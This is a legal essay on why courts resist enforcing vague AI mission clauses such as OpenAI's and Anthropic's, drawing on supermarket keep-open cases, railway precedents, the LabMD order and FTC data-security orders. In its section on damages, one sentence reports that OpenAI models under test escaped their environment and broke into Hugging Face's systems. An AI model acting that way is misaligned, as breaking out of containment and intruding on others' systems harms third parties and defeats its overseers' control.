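# Why courts resist enforcing vague purposes, and how to write AI mission obligations they can enforce

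## What an AI mission is and what a court can do about one

An AI mission is a statement of the public purpose for which a company develops artificial intelligence. Several leading developers have one, usually a single sentence about benefiting humanity that gives no date and names no specific recipient. This sentence, the mission clause, can appear in the legal document that creates the company, on a website, or in both. American courts have long experience holding companies and charities to specific promises, but much less holding anyone to a purpose this broad. A court's options when a company breaks its mission depend on where the clause appears, what kind of company adopted it, and the fairly short list of remedies a judge can order.

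### The words and where they stand

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has the best-known AI mission, which is "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". In its 2018 Charter, a statement of principles on its website, OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The mission statement also appears at the top of the OpenAI Foundation's home page and opens the policy agenda that OpenAI (2026) published in June.

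The copies of OpenAI's mission that count legally are in two certificates of incorporation, the documents that founders file with a state to create a corporation and set its purpose. One belongs to OpenAI's original nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, and the other to OpenAI Group PBC, the for-profit company that the Foundation controls. The mission is in Article III of the PBC's certificate. Both locations appear in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the agreement of 27 October 2025 on OpenAI's restructuring (the 2025 memorandum).

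The nonprofit's purpose was worded differently in its first certificate, from December 2015, which is attached to OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017) with California's charity registry. The specific purpose there is "to provide funding for research, development and distribution of technology related to artificial ...". The technology "will benefit the public", and the corporation will try to open-source it "when applicable". The clause does not mention AGI or humanity. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* (2025), whose signatories include former OpenAI employees and experts in corporate governance, quotes today's wording from the articles of incorporation, so the nonprofit had rewritten the clause by April 2025. This was not hard to do under its early bylaws, because the directors were also the corporation's only members and so voted on changes to the clause that bound them.

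The mission wording in OpenAI's annual tax returns has changed even more. Fortune (2026) counted six changes in nine filings. The Fletcher School's *Does AI Serve Society or Shareholders* compares two versions. The return for 2022 said the company was building AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return"; the version filed in late 2025 omits "safely" and the phrase about financial return. A tax return reports a purpose to the government but does not set one, so the omission of "safely" is at most evidence of how the company now interprets its mission.

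Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has had a mission clause in its certificate from the start. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) compared the versions filed up to 2024. The 2021 version refers to AI "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", which every later one replaces with "for the long term benefit of humanity". Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before the company sold shares to the public, gives its purpose on the opening pages as the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI", again for humanity's long-term benefit. The shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November, according to Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026), so the directors responsible for that purpose now also answer to public shareholders.

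By contrast, Google's motto in 2004, "Don't Be Evil", was not legally binding (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*), even though the company printed it in the prospectus for its share sale that year. Ortutay adds that critics have accused Google of abandoning the motto.

### Why the place matters

A certificate binds the directors because it limits what they may do in the corporation's name. An act beyond that limit is *ultra vires*, outside the corporation's powers, and a court can stop it or set it aside. Changing the certificate of a Delaware business corporation normally takes a board resolution, a stockholder vote and a filing with the state, and OpenAI Group also needs the Foundation's written approval to change Article III. A web page is much easier to change. If the comparison in index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since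 the 2018 version* is right, the newer principles on OpenAI's site have already moved away from the "we commit" language of the 2018 Charter.

The most concrete promise in that Charter is that OpenAI will stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI before it does. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), however, this promise would bind OpenAI Group only if it were in that company's certificate, and it isn't. The Charter also contains the sentence "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." A fiduciary duty is a legal duty to put someone else's interests ahead of one's own, and a company probably cannot give humanity an enforceable one just by announcing it on a website.

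The word "charter" can refer to two different documents here. American lawyers often use it for the certificate of incorporation, and the 2025 memorandum uses it for both the web page (paragraph 4) and the certificate (paragraph 19). Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI Must Remain Accountable to the Public and Its Charitable Purpose* proposes spelling out safety and benefit in "the charter of the PBC", meaning the certificate. The reason given is that a publicly filed document makes commitments "public and durable", which a page of principles does not.

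Consumer-protection law covers false statements to customers, including those on web pages, and investors can sue over a false statement in a prospectus. But these cases are about whether the company misled someone, so a successful one would not oblige the company to pursue its mission.

### Company forms, and who answers to whom

A nonprofit corporation has no owners who may take its profits. OpenAI's 2015 certificate irrevocably dedicates the corporation's property to its stated purposes. If the corporation dissolves, any assets left after it pays its debts must go to another tax-exempt body or to a government.

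A public benefit corporation (the "PBC" in both companies' names) has owners and may make money for them. Its directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects and the public benefit named in the certificate. The directors largely decide how to strike that balance; Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes this as "legal latitude". Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave Ortutay the example of Twitter in 2022. Elon Musk offered so much more than advisers thought the company was worth that, in Gadinis's view, the directors would have breached their duties by refusing, even if they thought Musk was the wrong person to own it. The public benefit form is meant to let directors weigh that kind of objection.

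Directors of any corporation owe it a duty of care, which requires them to inform themselves before they decide, and a duty of loyalty, which forbids them to put their own interests first. A nonprofit's directors must also further its mission, and the OpenAI Foundation's directors owe their duties to the mission and the public beneficiaries as well as to the corporation. Directors of a public benefit corporation must do the balancing, but as Not For Private Gain pointed out, they owe the intended beneficiaries no fiduciary duty that the beneficiaries or anyone acting for them could enforce.

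A charity's beneficiaries are the public at large, so the state attorney general acts for them. California's attorney general has "primary responsibility for supervising charitable trusts" and for seeing that charities keep to their articles. In Delaware the attorney general represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". This power over charities does not extend to public benefit corporations as such. It covers OpenAI Group because a nonprofit controls that company. Anthropic has no controlling nonprofit, and a trust elects most of its board.

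### What a court can do

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to have a new public benefit corporation run the business, while the nonprofit kept a block of shares and took up charitable work in fields such as health care and education. The company dropped the plan in 2025 after pressure from the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Suppose OpenAI had gone ahead and one of the attorneys general had sued.

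The mildest remedy the court could have given was a declaration of the parties' rights, such as a ruling that the certificate did not allow the nonprofit to give up control. A declaration settles who is right but does not order anyone to do anything. Ignoring it is not in itself an offence, although the winner can return to court and ask for an order.

An injunction is such an order. It can forbid an act, for example by barring the directors from signing the transfer. Courts are fairly comfortable with this kind because anyone can see whether the directors have signed. An injunction can also require an act, such as handing over records or appointing a director who sits on only one of the two boards. When the duty to act comes from a contract, an order to do what was promised, rather than pay for not doing it, is called specific performance. "Carry out your mission" is also grammatically an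 order to act, but it is harder for courts to enforce.

If the court doubts that the company will comply, or doesn't understand the subject well enough to tell whether it is complying, it can appoint a monitor or special master to inspect and report to the judge. It can also appoint a receiver to take over the property or the running of the organisation, but courts reserve this for serious cases.

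A court can enforce its orders through contempt, its power to punish disobedience. A judge can impose a fine that grows daily until the company complies, and can jail individuals. Directors who know of an order and help the company defy it risk being held in contempt themselves. Because somebody may go to prison for misreading an order, judges have good reason to be careful about what they put in it.

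The remaining remedy is money. When someone breaks a promise, American courts normally make them pay for the loss, and order them to keep the promise only if payment would be inadequate, as it usually is for a broken public mission.

One reason is that damages require a loss someone can measure. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Not For Private Gain (2026) examines the episode at length. Hugging Face can add up what the repairs cost, but nobody can put a dollar value on humanity's interest in OpenAI keeping control of its models. Paying humanity would be pointless anyway, because even the Foundation's whole stake in OpenAI Group, which Not For Private Gain puts at close to $200 billion, comes to about $24 for each person alive.

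It is also unclear who should pay whom. If OpenAI Group compensated the Foundation, which owned 26 percent of it at the restructuring, the Foundation would in effect bear about a quarter of the payment itself. If the Foundation's directors were at fault, making the Foundation pay would only take money from the charity they had failed, and few directors, if any, have enough money to cover the damage themselves.

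And money may be no substitute for control. The signatories of the April 2025 letter argued that no sum would advance the nonprofit's purpose more than control over one of the world's leading AI companies. That is an advocate's claim, and a large enough sum might make it false, but later events give it some support. The Foundation ended up with 26 percent of the company, more than the 9 to 19 percent that Not For Private Gain estimated for the stake reportedly under discussion in January 2025. Yet the group considered the nonprofit's power over safety decisions the most important improvement, and it still regretted the loss of the nonprofit's right to govern AGI once somebody builds it.

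Money is sometimes an adequate remedy. When a charity sells an asset too cheaply, the loss is financial and money can repair it. Delaware's attorney general hired the investment bank Moelis & Company to help check, among other things, that the nonprofit was getting fair financial treatment. If the complaint is that the company no longer serves humanity, the argument will be about court orders instead. To get one, a plaintiff normally has to show first that money is inadequate. But the vagueness that makes the loss impossible to price also makes the order hard to write.

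### Three questions about any mission clause

Anyone who wants a court to enforce a mission has to get past three questions:

1. Would a court order this kind of performance?
2. Is the wording exact enough for an order?
3. Is there anyone who may ask?

These are easy to confuse because "ensure AGI benefits all of humanity" raises difficulties with all of them. Small changes to the sentence show how they differ.

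Even if the mission were perfectly drafted, a judge would hesitate to enforce it. The Charter already defines AGI, and the certificate could also define "benefits" by an agreed index of welfare and say whether "all" means every person or people on the whole. The terms would then be clear, and Delaware's attorney general could ask a court to enforce them. But the judge would have to order one company to bring about a worldwide result over decades, when much of that result depends on governments and rival developers, and the parties would return to court every few months to argue about progress.

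The clause could be rewritten as a prohibition: OpenAI must not deploy AGI in a way that harms humanity. Courts often order parties not to do something, and the attorney general could still ask for such an order. But an engineer planning a release could not tell from that wording whether going ahead would be contempt of court.

Someone might derive a specific duty from the mission, such as a duty to give the company's safety committee the full test results fourteen days before any release. A court could easily order that, and a clerk could check whether the company had complied. But if the duty appears only on the company's website, and the company has promised it to nobody in particular, there may be no one with the right to sue.

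## Would a court order the company to perform?

A judge may refuse to order a company to carry out even a clear mission, because the court might have to rule on compliance repeatedly. Judges have developed this "supervision objection" mainly in disputes about railways, landlords and shops. Its fullest statement comes from a 1997 House of Lords case about a supermarket, when the Lords was still the United Kingdom's highest court.

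### A supermarket in Sheffield

Argyll Stores, which ran the Safeway chain, had a 35-year lease from August 1979 on the largest shop in the Hillsborough Shopping Centre in Sheffield. The lease contained a keep-open covenant, a promise to keep the premises "open for retail trade during the usual hours of business in the locality". The centre had about 25 shops and Safeway was its greatest attraction, according to the Lords' opinions in *Co-operative Insurance Society Ltd v Argyll Stores (Holdings) Ltd*, as printed by Estates Gazette.

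In 1994 Argyll decided to close 27 supermarkets that were losing money or earning too little. The Hillsborough shop had lost about £70,000 in the previous year. In early April 1995 Argyll announced that it would close the shop on 6 May. The landlord, the Co-operative Insurance Society, wrote to protest and offered to negotiate a temporary rent cut if Argyll stayed until someone else took the lease. It got no reply because the manager who should have answered had lost his job in the reorganisation. Argyll closed the shop on 6 May and stripped out the fittings within two weeks.

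Argyll admitted the breach and agreed to pay damages. The landlord wanted Argyll to reopen the supermarket and keep it open for the 19 years left on the lease or until a new tenant took over.

Judge Maddocks, who tried the case, refused to order Argyll to run the shop. English courts had a settled practice of not ordering anyone to run a business, and he thought there were good reasons for it. A court can easily punish someone for failing to do one well-defined act, but it can't so easily punish someone for running a business in the wrong way. Refitting the shop would also cost over £1 million. And although Argyll had broken the covenant knowingly, the courts' practice had led it to expect that it would only have to pay damages.

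The Court of Appeal reversed him by two votes to one. *Remedy of Specific Performance* (Yeo, 1998) describes the three judges' reasoning. Leggatt and Roch thought the covenant was clear enough for a court to tell Argyll what it had to do. They also thought damages would not cover all the harm, because the landlord could not recover the neighbouring shops' losses, and they strongly disapproved of Argyll's conduct. Millett had little sympathy for Argyll either, but he dissented. Companies had signed leases for years knowing what courts would and wouldn't order, and he thought an order of indefinite length would expose Argyll to potentially unlimited losses.

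All five Lords agreed with the trial judge. By then their decision affected little except legal costs, because Argyll had transferred the lease to another tenant before the Court of Appeal's order took effect.

### Lord Hoffmann's reasons

Lord Hoffmann gave the reasons, and the other four judges agreed with him. He said the settled practice did not depend entirely on damages being adequate. An earlier judge had refused to make a local authority keep an airfield running, and had not asked whether money would compensate the company that used it. Someone suing over an AI mission may therefore lose even though they can probably show that money is no substitute for performance.

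Hoffmann explained that "constant supervision" means the parties repeatedly returning to court to ask whether the defendant has broken the order, not a court official standing in the shop. The court may have to give "an indefinite series of such rulings". An order to develop AI safely would invite the same repeated applications, because every new model, staff cut or commercial partnership could prompt another one.

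The court could enforce its order only through contempt, which Hoffmann thought too severe for settling disputes over how to run a business. Managers who had wanted to close the shop would have to make every decision under threat of a fine or prison. Because a finding of contempt is so serious, each application would also lead to lengthy and expensive litigation, whereas a court can assess damages once. In an AI company, the threat might also distort safety decisions by pushing managers towards whatever is easiest to defend in court.

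The covenant was also imprecise. It did not specify how much trade Argyll had to do or on how much of the floor, and it left some doubt about what kind. Hoffmann said that a promise can be definite enough to make a valid contract, and to support a claim for damages, and still be too vague for a court to order its performance. The Court of Appeal had assumed that Argyll, once back in the shop, would run it properly out of self-interest. Hoffmann replied that a company which would rather close might do the minimum the covenant allowed and spend its money on better shops. Its duty came from the covenant, not from its past trading. For the same reason, an AI company's present safety practices do not determine what its mission clause will require once the company wants to change them.

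Hoffmann's remaining worry was that an order would give the landlord too much bargaining power. If Argyll had reopened and gone on losing £70,000 a year for 19 years, the losses and the refit together would have come to about £2.3 million, before discounting for the delay. Suppose the closure cost the landlord £500,000 (an invented figure). The landlord could then demand £2 million to release Argyll from the order, four times its own loss, and Argyll would still gain by paying. Hoffmann thought this unjust, because contract law is supposed to give claimants what they were promised, not punish the other side. The objection is weaker when an attorney general holds the order, because an attorney general can't pocket the money, though an official could use a vague order to extract concessions on other matters. The objection would apply fully to a rival company that somehow obtained such an order.

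He did not claim that any one of these reasons would always be enough, and he allowed for exceptions, such as a gross breach of personal faith. He contrasted Argyll with Victorian railway companies that took people's land and then refused to build the stations they had promised in return. An AI company that accepted donations made because of its mission and then dropped the mission would resemble those railway companies more than Argyll.

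### Activities and results

English courts sometimes order builders to build and landlords to repair. Hoffmann reconciled those orders with his decision by distinguishing orders to carry on an activity from orders to achieve a result. When a court orders a result, even a complicated one, it can inspect the finished work and decide whether it complies. An activity like running a shop has no finished work to inspect, and the parties can argue about compliance for as long as the activity continues.

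A duty to publish a safety report by 1 March requires the company to achieve a result. The court can check whether the report is on the company's website on 2 March, and it needs to rule only once. Running a safe laboratory is an activity with no end date, so a judge would have to assess the company's staffing, security and testing every time somebody complained. A duty to achieve a result can still be too vague, though. An order to publish an "adequate" report lets the parties dispute what counts as adequate, and Hoffmann said that a court may refuse to order even a result if it cannot state the terms precisely.

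A contract can often meet the same need through a duty to appoint someone or a duty to ensure that the person does the job. Berryman's *The Specific Performance Damages Continuum* (1985) describes an 1893 case in which the English Court of Appeal would not enforce a landlord's promise to provide a porter for the length of a lease. Yet in Posner v Scott-Lewis, reported in 1987, a judge ordered a landlord to employ a resident porter. A court can check whether someone has the job far more easily than it can check the porter's daily attendance. Similarly, a judge would more readily order an AI company to appoint a head of safety by a given date than to ensure that the head of safety does the job well.

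Grammatically, "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity" describes a result, but until the outcome was known, a judge could only assess how the company was pursuing it, which is an activity. The distinction between results and activities helps only because a court can wait until a result is complete and then judge it. Here there is no identifiable date of completion, and if AGI turned out very badly, there might be nothing left for a court to order.

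### A supermarket in Edinburgh

Four days after the Sheffield shop closed, Safeway announced that it would also close its Presto supermarket in the Wester Hailes district of Edinburgh. As in Sheffield, a 1979 lease required the shop to stay open, this time until March 2009. But within weeks, Scottish judges ordered Safeway to keep trading while the case went on. They made the order final in 1998, and the appeal judges upheld it in 2000 with one small change of wording. Their opinions appear in Estates Gazette's *Highland & Universal Properties Ltd v Safeway Properties Ltd*.

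Part of the explanation is that Scots law has for more than 300 years let the victim of a broken contract choose between performance and damages, whereas in England specific performance is an exception that the judge may allow. A Scottish court can refuse to order performance only for a very strong reason, such as a burden on the defendant grossly out of proportion to the claimant's benefit.

Safeway could not show a burden like that, because it failed to prove that continuing to trade would leave it worse off than closing the shop and remaining the tenant. Its landlord was refurbishing the centre, where the supermarket had about half the space and paid over a quarter of the rent. In Sheffield, by contrast, the shop was losing money and Argyll had already emptied it.

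The Scottish judges also disagreed with some of Hoffmann's predictions. Scottish courts had routinely made temporary keep-open orders for about five years, and the judges knew of no flood of applications and no obvious trouble with enforcement. They were less worried about contempt because a Scottish court punishes only wilful disobedience. If a company has misunderstood its order, the court can say so and give it another chance to comply.

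The judges were also more relaxed about wording. The lease required Safeway to stay open for "normal hours of business" and to sell goods of the kind found in "a high class retail store". Safeway said nobody could define either phrase. Lord Kingarth, who wrote the main opinion, thought people could recognise a high-class store well enough, and he adopted an earlier judge's view that a court should not test an order by its borderline cases. He found the hours harder, and dealt with them by adding "in the retail trade" to the order. He also noted that a court awarding damages instead would face the same loose wording, because it would still have to work out what proper performance would have been.

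The Scottish experience is evidence that Hoffmann overstated the danger. But that evidence is judges' general impression of a few years of mostly temporary orders, all concerning premises such as shops and bank branches. A landlord can easily see whether a supermarket is open, while an AI company's neglect of its mission would rarely be so obvious.

### The American rules

American courts weigh much the same considerations. They often follow the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a summary of the law by the American Law Institute, though it does not bind them. Under section 362, a court will not order performance unless the contract's terms are certain enough to base an order on. Under section 366, it will refuse if enforcing or supervising the order would burden the court out of proportion to the benefit of the order and the harm of refusing it.

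High stakes help a claimant under section 366, because a judge might well accept years of difficult supervision to keep a dangerous model under control. But they don't help under section 362, since they don't make "benefits all of humanity" any more certain. Both sections are contract rules, so they fit an agreement like the 2025 memorandum better than a clause in a certificate of incorporation, to which a court would apply them only by analogy.

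The best-known refusal came from the U.S. Supreme Court in *Texas and Pacific Railway Company v. Marshall* (1890). The city of Marshall, Texas, gave the railway 66 acres that had cost the city $60,000, and the county added $300,000 in bonds. In return, the company agreed to "permanently establish" its eastern terminus and its Texas offices in the city, and to build its main workshops there. It did so, but after about eight years it began moving operations elsewhere.

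The Court held that the railway had kept its promise. "Permanent" did not mean forever, and it was enough that the company had no plan to leave when it came. Anyone who wanted a perpetual obligation should have said so unambiguously. Even if they had, the Court said, it would not have ordered the railway back. A judge would have had to keep checking whether the company had restored every office and workshop, and in good faith. The Court considered this "an endless duty" unsuited to a court, and thought a single award of damages was better.

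The railway won partly because the Court thought letting it move might be better for the public. AI companies will probably argue similarly that humanity's interest requires them to stay free to restructure. A phrase such as Anthropic's "for the long term benefit of humanity" is also at least as open to a narrow reading as "permanently" was.

Only a year later, in *Joy v. St. Louis* (1891), the U.S. Supreme Court enforced a duty with no end date. An 1875 agreement gave a railway a route across Forest Park in St. Louis, and the park commissioners spent $40,000 to help build the line. The railway had to let other companies use its route through the park and on to the city's main station, for a fair payment, so that nobody would need to lay more tracks across the park. Its successor, the Wabash company, refused to let another railway use the route, and the Court required it to do so.

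Damages would have been a poor remedy, because the excluded railway would have had to sue repeatedly. The Court also gave weight to the public's interest in both the park and the trains. It was not worried about endless supervision, because the lower court had built its order from rules already in force for running trains on the line, and judges would have to act only if someone disturbed those rules. Wabash kept control of the timetable, and the newcomer's trains had to leave an eight-minute gap around Wabash's own.

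The length of a duty matters less than one might expect. According to a headnote in the Federal Reporter, another federal court followed *Joy* and was willing to enforce a 999-year agreement to share tracks. But in *Pullman Palace Car Co. v. Texas & Pacific R. Co.* (1882), the Circuit Court for the Eastern District of Texas refused to enforce promises lasting only nine years, because they were intricate and covered a vast railway system.

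Judge Ross (1975), in *Laclede Gas Company v. Amoco Oil Company*, gave the supervision objection even less weight. Amoco had agreed to supply propane to housing developments in Missouri until natural gas reached them. In 1973, after quarrels over a shortage and a price rise, it announced it was ending the agreement. Ross's court told the trial judge to order Amoco to keep supplying propane, even though it might have to do so for 10 to 15 years. He wrote that courts frequently ignore the supervision rule when the public interest is involved, and here households needed the propane. One of the pricing terms was unclear and the contract had no fixed end, but the trial judge could settle both points from the evidence.

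The litigation continued after the order. Less than nine months later, in *Laclede Gas Company v. Amoco Oil Company* (1976), the Eighth Circuit dismissed Laclede's third appeal in the case, which was about the terms on which it had won.

An attorney general who sued to enforce an AI mission would certainly cite *Joy* and *Laclede*, since few claims involve the public interest more plainly. Both are good authority that a court may take on extra work for the public's sake. But those cases concerned train service and propane deliveries, where it was easy to tell whether the trains and the propane had arrived.

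### Is the objection overrated?

In a 1972 case, the English judge Robert Megarry observed that courts do not normally send officers to supervise performance. He said people obey court orders because they know they can go to prison if someone proves they disobeyed. The Court of Appeal relied on remarks like this one when it ruled against Argyll.

The critics also have some historical support. Berryman found that English judges of the eighteenth century were willing to enforce building contracts and worried little about supervision. In 1708 the court had each side choose two neighbouring gentlemen to oversee the work, with a church official to decide if they disagreed. By Berryman's account, courts did not treat inability to supervise as a distinct ground for refusal until the porter case of 1893. Eight years later, a senior judge said he had "never seen the force" of that objection in building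 cases.

The American law professor Alan Schwartz argued on economic grounds in a 1979 article, "The Case for Specific Performance", that courts should routinely order performance when claimants ask for it. Making an unwilling party perform is slow and risky, so claimants who would be satisfied with money will usually take it, and those who ask for performance probably need it. If he is right, few people will ask for an order that they expect to spend years policing.

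English courts have sometimes ordered parties to keep performing a contract over a long period. *Specific Performance and Unascertained Goods* describes a 1974 order to keep supplying a petrol station with fuel. In 2002 a court ordered an insolvent manufacturer to go on making chassis for Land Rover, unless the receiver in charge decided in good faith to close the business. Outside contract law, American judges have supervised entire prison and school systems.

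Hoffmann replied to Megarry that nobody had ever imagined officers in the shop. The burden on the court comes from having to make repeated rulings, and fear of prison does not reduce it if the parties honestly disagree about what the order means. He was also unimpressed by the argument that such orders tend to work in practice. A frightened defendant may do more than it promised, or pay to be let off, and he disliked orders that "work only if no one inquires too closely into what they mean". Schwartz's argument also has a gap here. It relies on claimants to be choosy because they suffer if the order is a bad one. An attorney general with a political reason to sue, or a campaign group with a cause, may be less choosy, and much of the burden would fall on the court.

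The critics seem to be right about shops, fuel and railway tracks, where people in the trade already know what performance looks like. People have no such shared understanding of what it means to develop AI for humanity's benefit, and an AI company would have the money and lawyers to contest every ruling. So the objection remains strong against an order to pursue the mission itself, though it is weak against many of the particular duties that someone might derive from the mission.

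### A checklist for the drafter

- Give the duty a finishing date. If the work never ends, divide it into dated acts, such as a report every quarter.
- Write down the least that the company could do and still comply. If that is not good enough, the wording needs to ask for more.
- Decide what a judge would look at to tell whether the company has complied. A document, an appointment or a measurement will do, but "good management" won't.
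- Where a duty has to continue, attach the written procedures that the company already follows, and say who may change them.
- Say what brings the duty to an end. If it is meant to last for ever, say that in so many words, and expect a court to resist.
- Require a warning, and time to put things right, before anyone can ask for a finding of contempt.
- Record why money would not repair a breach and which members of the public it would hurt. The court can disagree, but it will have something to weigh against the burden of supervision.

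## Is the wording precise enough for an order?

A judge might be willing to supervise an AI company for years because so much is at stake, but would still have to write an order. Courts punish people for disobeying an order only if it stated what they had to do, so an order must be more definite than a contract or a statute.

Argyll's keep-open covenant, for instance, was too imprecise for an order but precise enough for damages. Statutes can be even less precise. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, enforces a law that bans "unfair" business practices without defining "unfair", because Congress thought it impossible to list every unfair practice. The law also bans deception, and the FTC has used it to police computer security. Messieh (2024), in *"Reasonable" cybersecurity in forty-seven cases*, counted 47 such actions.

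A company accused of unfairness can argue at trial about what counts as unfair. That argument should be over by the time of a contempt hearing, when the judge should only have to decide whether the company did what the order required.

### An order nobody would explain

Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 65(d) sets the requirement for federal courts. The current text, reproduced in the University of Iowa's *Title VIII. Provisional and Final Remedies (Rules 64-71)*, requires every injunction to give its reasons, "state its terms specifically", and describe in reasonable detail the acts it forbids or requires, without referring to the complaint or another document. Delaware's Court of Chancery, where a suit over OpenAI's certificate might well be brought, has a very similar rule.

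The leading case on the federal rule is *International Longshoremen's Association, Local 1291 v. Philadelphia Marine Trade Association* (1967), which the U.S. Supreme Court decided after a series of dock strikes. Employers in the port of Philadelphia sometimes told dockers who had reported for work in the morning not to start until the afternoon. The union thought the men were due four hours' pay for the lost morning, at least in some bad-weather delays. The employers thought they owed one hour's pay, and in June 1965 an arbitrator agreed with them.

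More stoppages followed, and the employers went to court. The union's lawyer argued that the new disputes were different, partly because the men had not received notice of the delay by 7:30 a.m. The judge did not rule on that argument. He ordered the union "to comply with and to abide by" the arbitrator's award. When the lawyer asked several times what this meant, the judge replied, "You read the English language and I do."

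After another strike in February 1966, the judge held the union in contempt and fined it $100,000 a day. Nobody had told the union which act broke the order. At different points in the hearing, the violation seemed to be the strike, the union's request for a grievance meeting, or its officials' failure to tell the men that the stoppage was unauthorised.

The Supreme Court threw out the order and the fine. The award stated how to read a contract clause but did not command anyone to do anything, so the union could not tell how to comply with it. Justice Stewart wrote that contempt is "a potent weapon" and can be "a deadly one" when the order behind it is too vague to understand.

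An order requiring OpenAI Group to comply with Article III of its certificate would have the same faults. It would refer the directors to another document, which contains a purpose but no instructions.

Even an order about something concrete can be too vague. In a recent Texas case, a trial judge told Stephen F. Austin State University to "preserve" its women's beach volleyball, bowling and golf teams, and all its other women's varsity teams, while a lawsuit continued. The Fifth Circuit held that this was not specific enough for Rule 65(d). It was clear which teams the judge meant, but not whether a team could lose its coach or half its budget and still count as preserved. An order telling an AI company to "preserve safety research" would raise the same difficulty.

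### The laboratory and the "reasonably designed" programme

The Eleventh Circuit's *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2018) is the closest precedent for an order to run something responsibly. LabMD was a cancer-testing laboratory. In about 2005 someone, probably the billing manager, installed the file-sharing program LimeWire on the manager's computer, against company policy. This opened the manager's documents folder to a network with two to five million users online at any time. From July 2007 to May 2008 the folder held a 1,718-page file of personal information about 9,300 people, including Social Security numbers and laboratory test codes.

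Tiversa, a data-security firm, downloaded the file in February 2008 and tried to sell LabMD its services. It falsely told LabMD that other people were searching for and downloading the file. LabMD refused, and in 2009 Tiversa arranged for the FTC to receive the file.

The FTC filed a complaint against LabMD in 2013. An administrative judge dismissed it for lack of proof that consumers had suffered substantial injury or were likely to, but the commissioners reversed that decision in July 2016. They ordered LabMD to establish and maintain a security programme "reasonably designed" to protect personal information, with safeguards "appropriate" to the company's size and activities and the sensitivity of the data. The order would run for at least 20 years. LabMD had already stopped operating but still existed as a company and held the patients' data.

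The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, assumed for the sake of argument that LabMD's poor security had broken the law, but it still set aside the FTC's order. Judge Tjoflat explained why by imagining what would happen if a trial court had issued the same order and the FTC came back to enforce it.

The FTC tells the court that LabMD has not implemented some measure, "x", so its programme is not reasonably designed. LabMD's expert testifies that a reasonable programme doesn't need x, and an equally qualified expert for the FTC testifies that it does. The order does not mention x and gives the judge no way to choose between the experts. Contempt requires clear and convincing proof, so the FTC loses.

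Suppose the judge sides with the FTC and tells LabMD to add x. The judge has then changed the order at a hearing that was only supposed to establish whether LabMD had obeyed it. If x is not enough, the FTC will return to ask for y, and later for z. Tjoflat thought this would be as if the FTC were LabMD's chief executive and the court its operating officer.

When the court ruled, a company that broke an FTC order faced a penalty of up to $41,484 for each violation, or for each day of a continuing violation, which could total about $15 million over a year. The court said that penalties this large for disobeying an imprecise order might deny a company due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair treatment.

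Tjoflat's example is a hard case, in which two equally good experts disagree about a single measure. If LabMD had left patients' records on a public website without a password, no competent expert would have called that reasonable, and a judge could have said so without redesigning the programme. The Scottish judges in the Safeway case refused to test an order by its borderline cases, and the order against LabMD might have survived under their approach. But a company that wants to resist an order will focus on the borderline cases. In AI safety, most of the argument is already about such cases, because experts disagree about which tests and safeguards a powerful model needs.

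The court also described an order it could have enforced. If the FTC's complaint had been only about LimeWire, the FTC could have ordered LabMD to make it impossible for employees to install unauthorised programs. An inspector could check that by trying to install one. This wording is stricter than "reasonably designed", because a single gap would be a breach however hard LabMD had tried to close it. A company that negotiates for exact wording may therefore lose the defence that it made reasonable efforts.

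### What the FTC wrote instead

The FTC changed its standard terms the following year. In *New and improved FTC data security orders*, Smith (2020), then director of the agency's consumer-protection bureau, said the FTC had been "mindful" of LabMD and pointed to seven orders from 2019 with more specific security requirements, stricter outside assessments and more responsibility for senior managers.

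One of the seven was against DealerBuilt, which sells software to car dealers. According to the FTC (2019), a hacker got into the company's backup database in late October 2016 and reached unencrypted personal information, including Social Security numbers. The table compares the FTC's order in that case, *In the Matter of LightYear Dealer Technologies, LLC*, with LabMD's order and other early ones. The description of the assessor's earlier duties comes from Fenwick's *FTC Toughening Stance on Data Security*.

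| | LabMD and other early orders | DealerBuilt, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| General duty | A programme "reasonably designed" to protect personal information | A programme that "protects" personal information and, "at a minimum", includes the listed measures |
| Safeguards | "Appropriate" ones, plus five required items that the Eleventh Circuit found equally vague | Encrypt all Social Security numbers and financial account information; accept database connections only from approved addresses; train every employee once a year |
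| Testing | No set method or interval in the terms the court quoted | Scan the network for weaknesses every four months and stage a trial break-in every year, and do both promptly after a reportable breach |
| Outside assessor | Lists the safeguards, explains why they are appropriate and certifies that the programme is effective enough | Identifies gaps, cites specific evidence and never relies only on management's word; the FTC may reject the company's choice of assessor |
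| Executive | No yearly certification | A senior manager certifies each year that the company has complied and knows of no serious breach that it has neither corrected nor disclosed |

Most of the new terms would hold up in the hearing Tjoflat imagined. If the FTC alleged that DealerBuilt had not scanned its network between January and June, the question would be whether the company could produce the scan, and neither side would need an expert on what is reasonable. The encryption term also directly addresses the failure alleged in the complaint, which is how Smith said the FTC chose its safeguards.

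But the general duty is still open-ended. The listed measures are only a minimum, so the FTC could say that a company that had taken them all still lacked a programme that "protects" the data. Experts would then have to argue about x in court again. DealerBuilt must also use safeguards that "control for" the risks it finds, and hire suppliers "capable of" protecting information. This may be why Meal, Visser and colleagues (2020) called their article *FTC Data Security Consent Orders Are New But Not Improved*.

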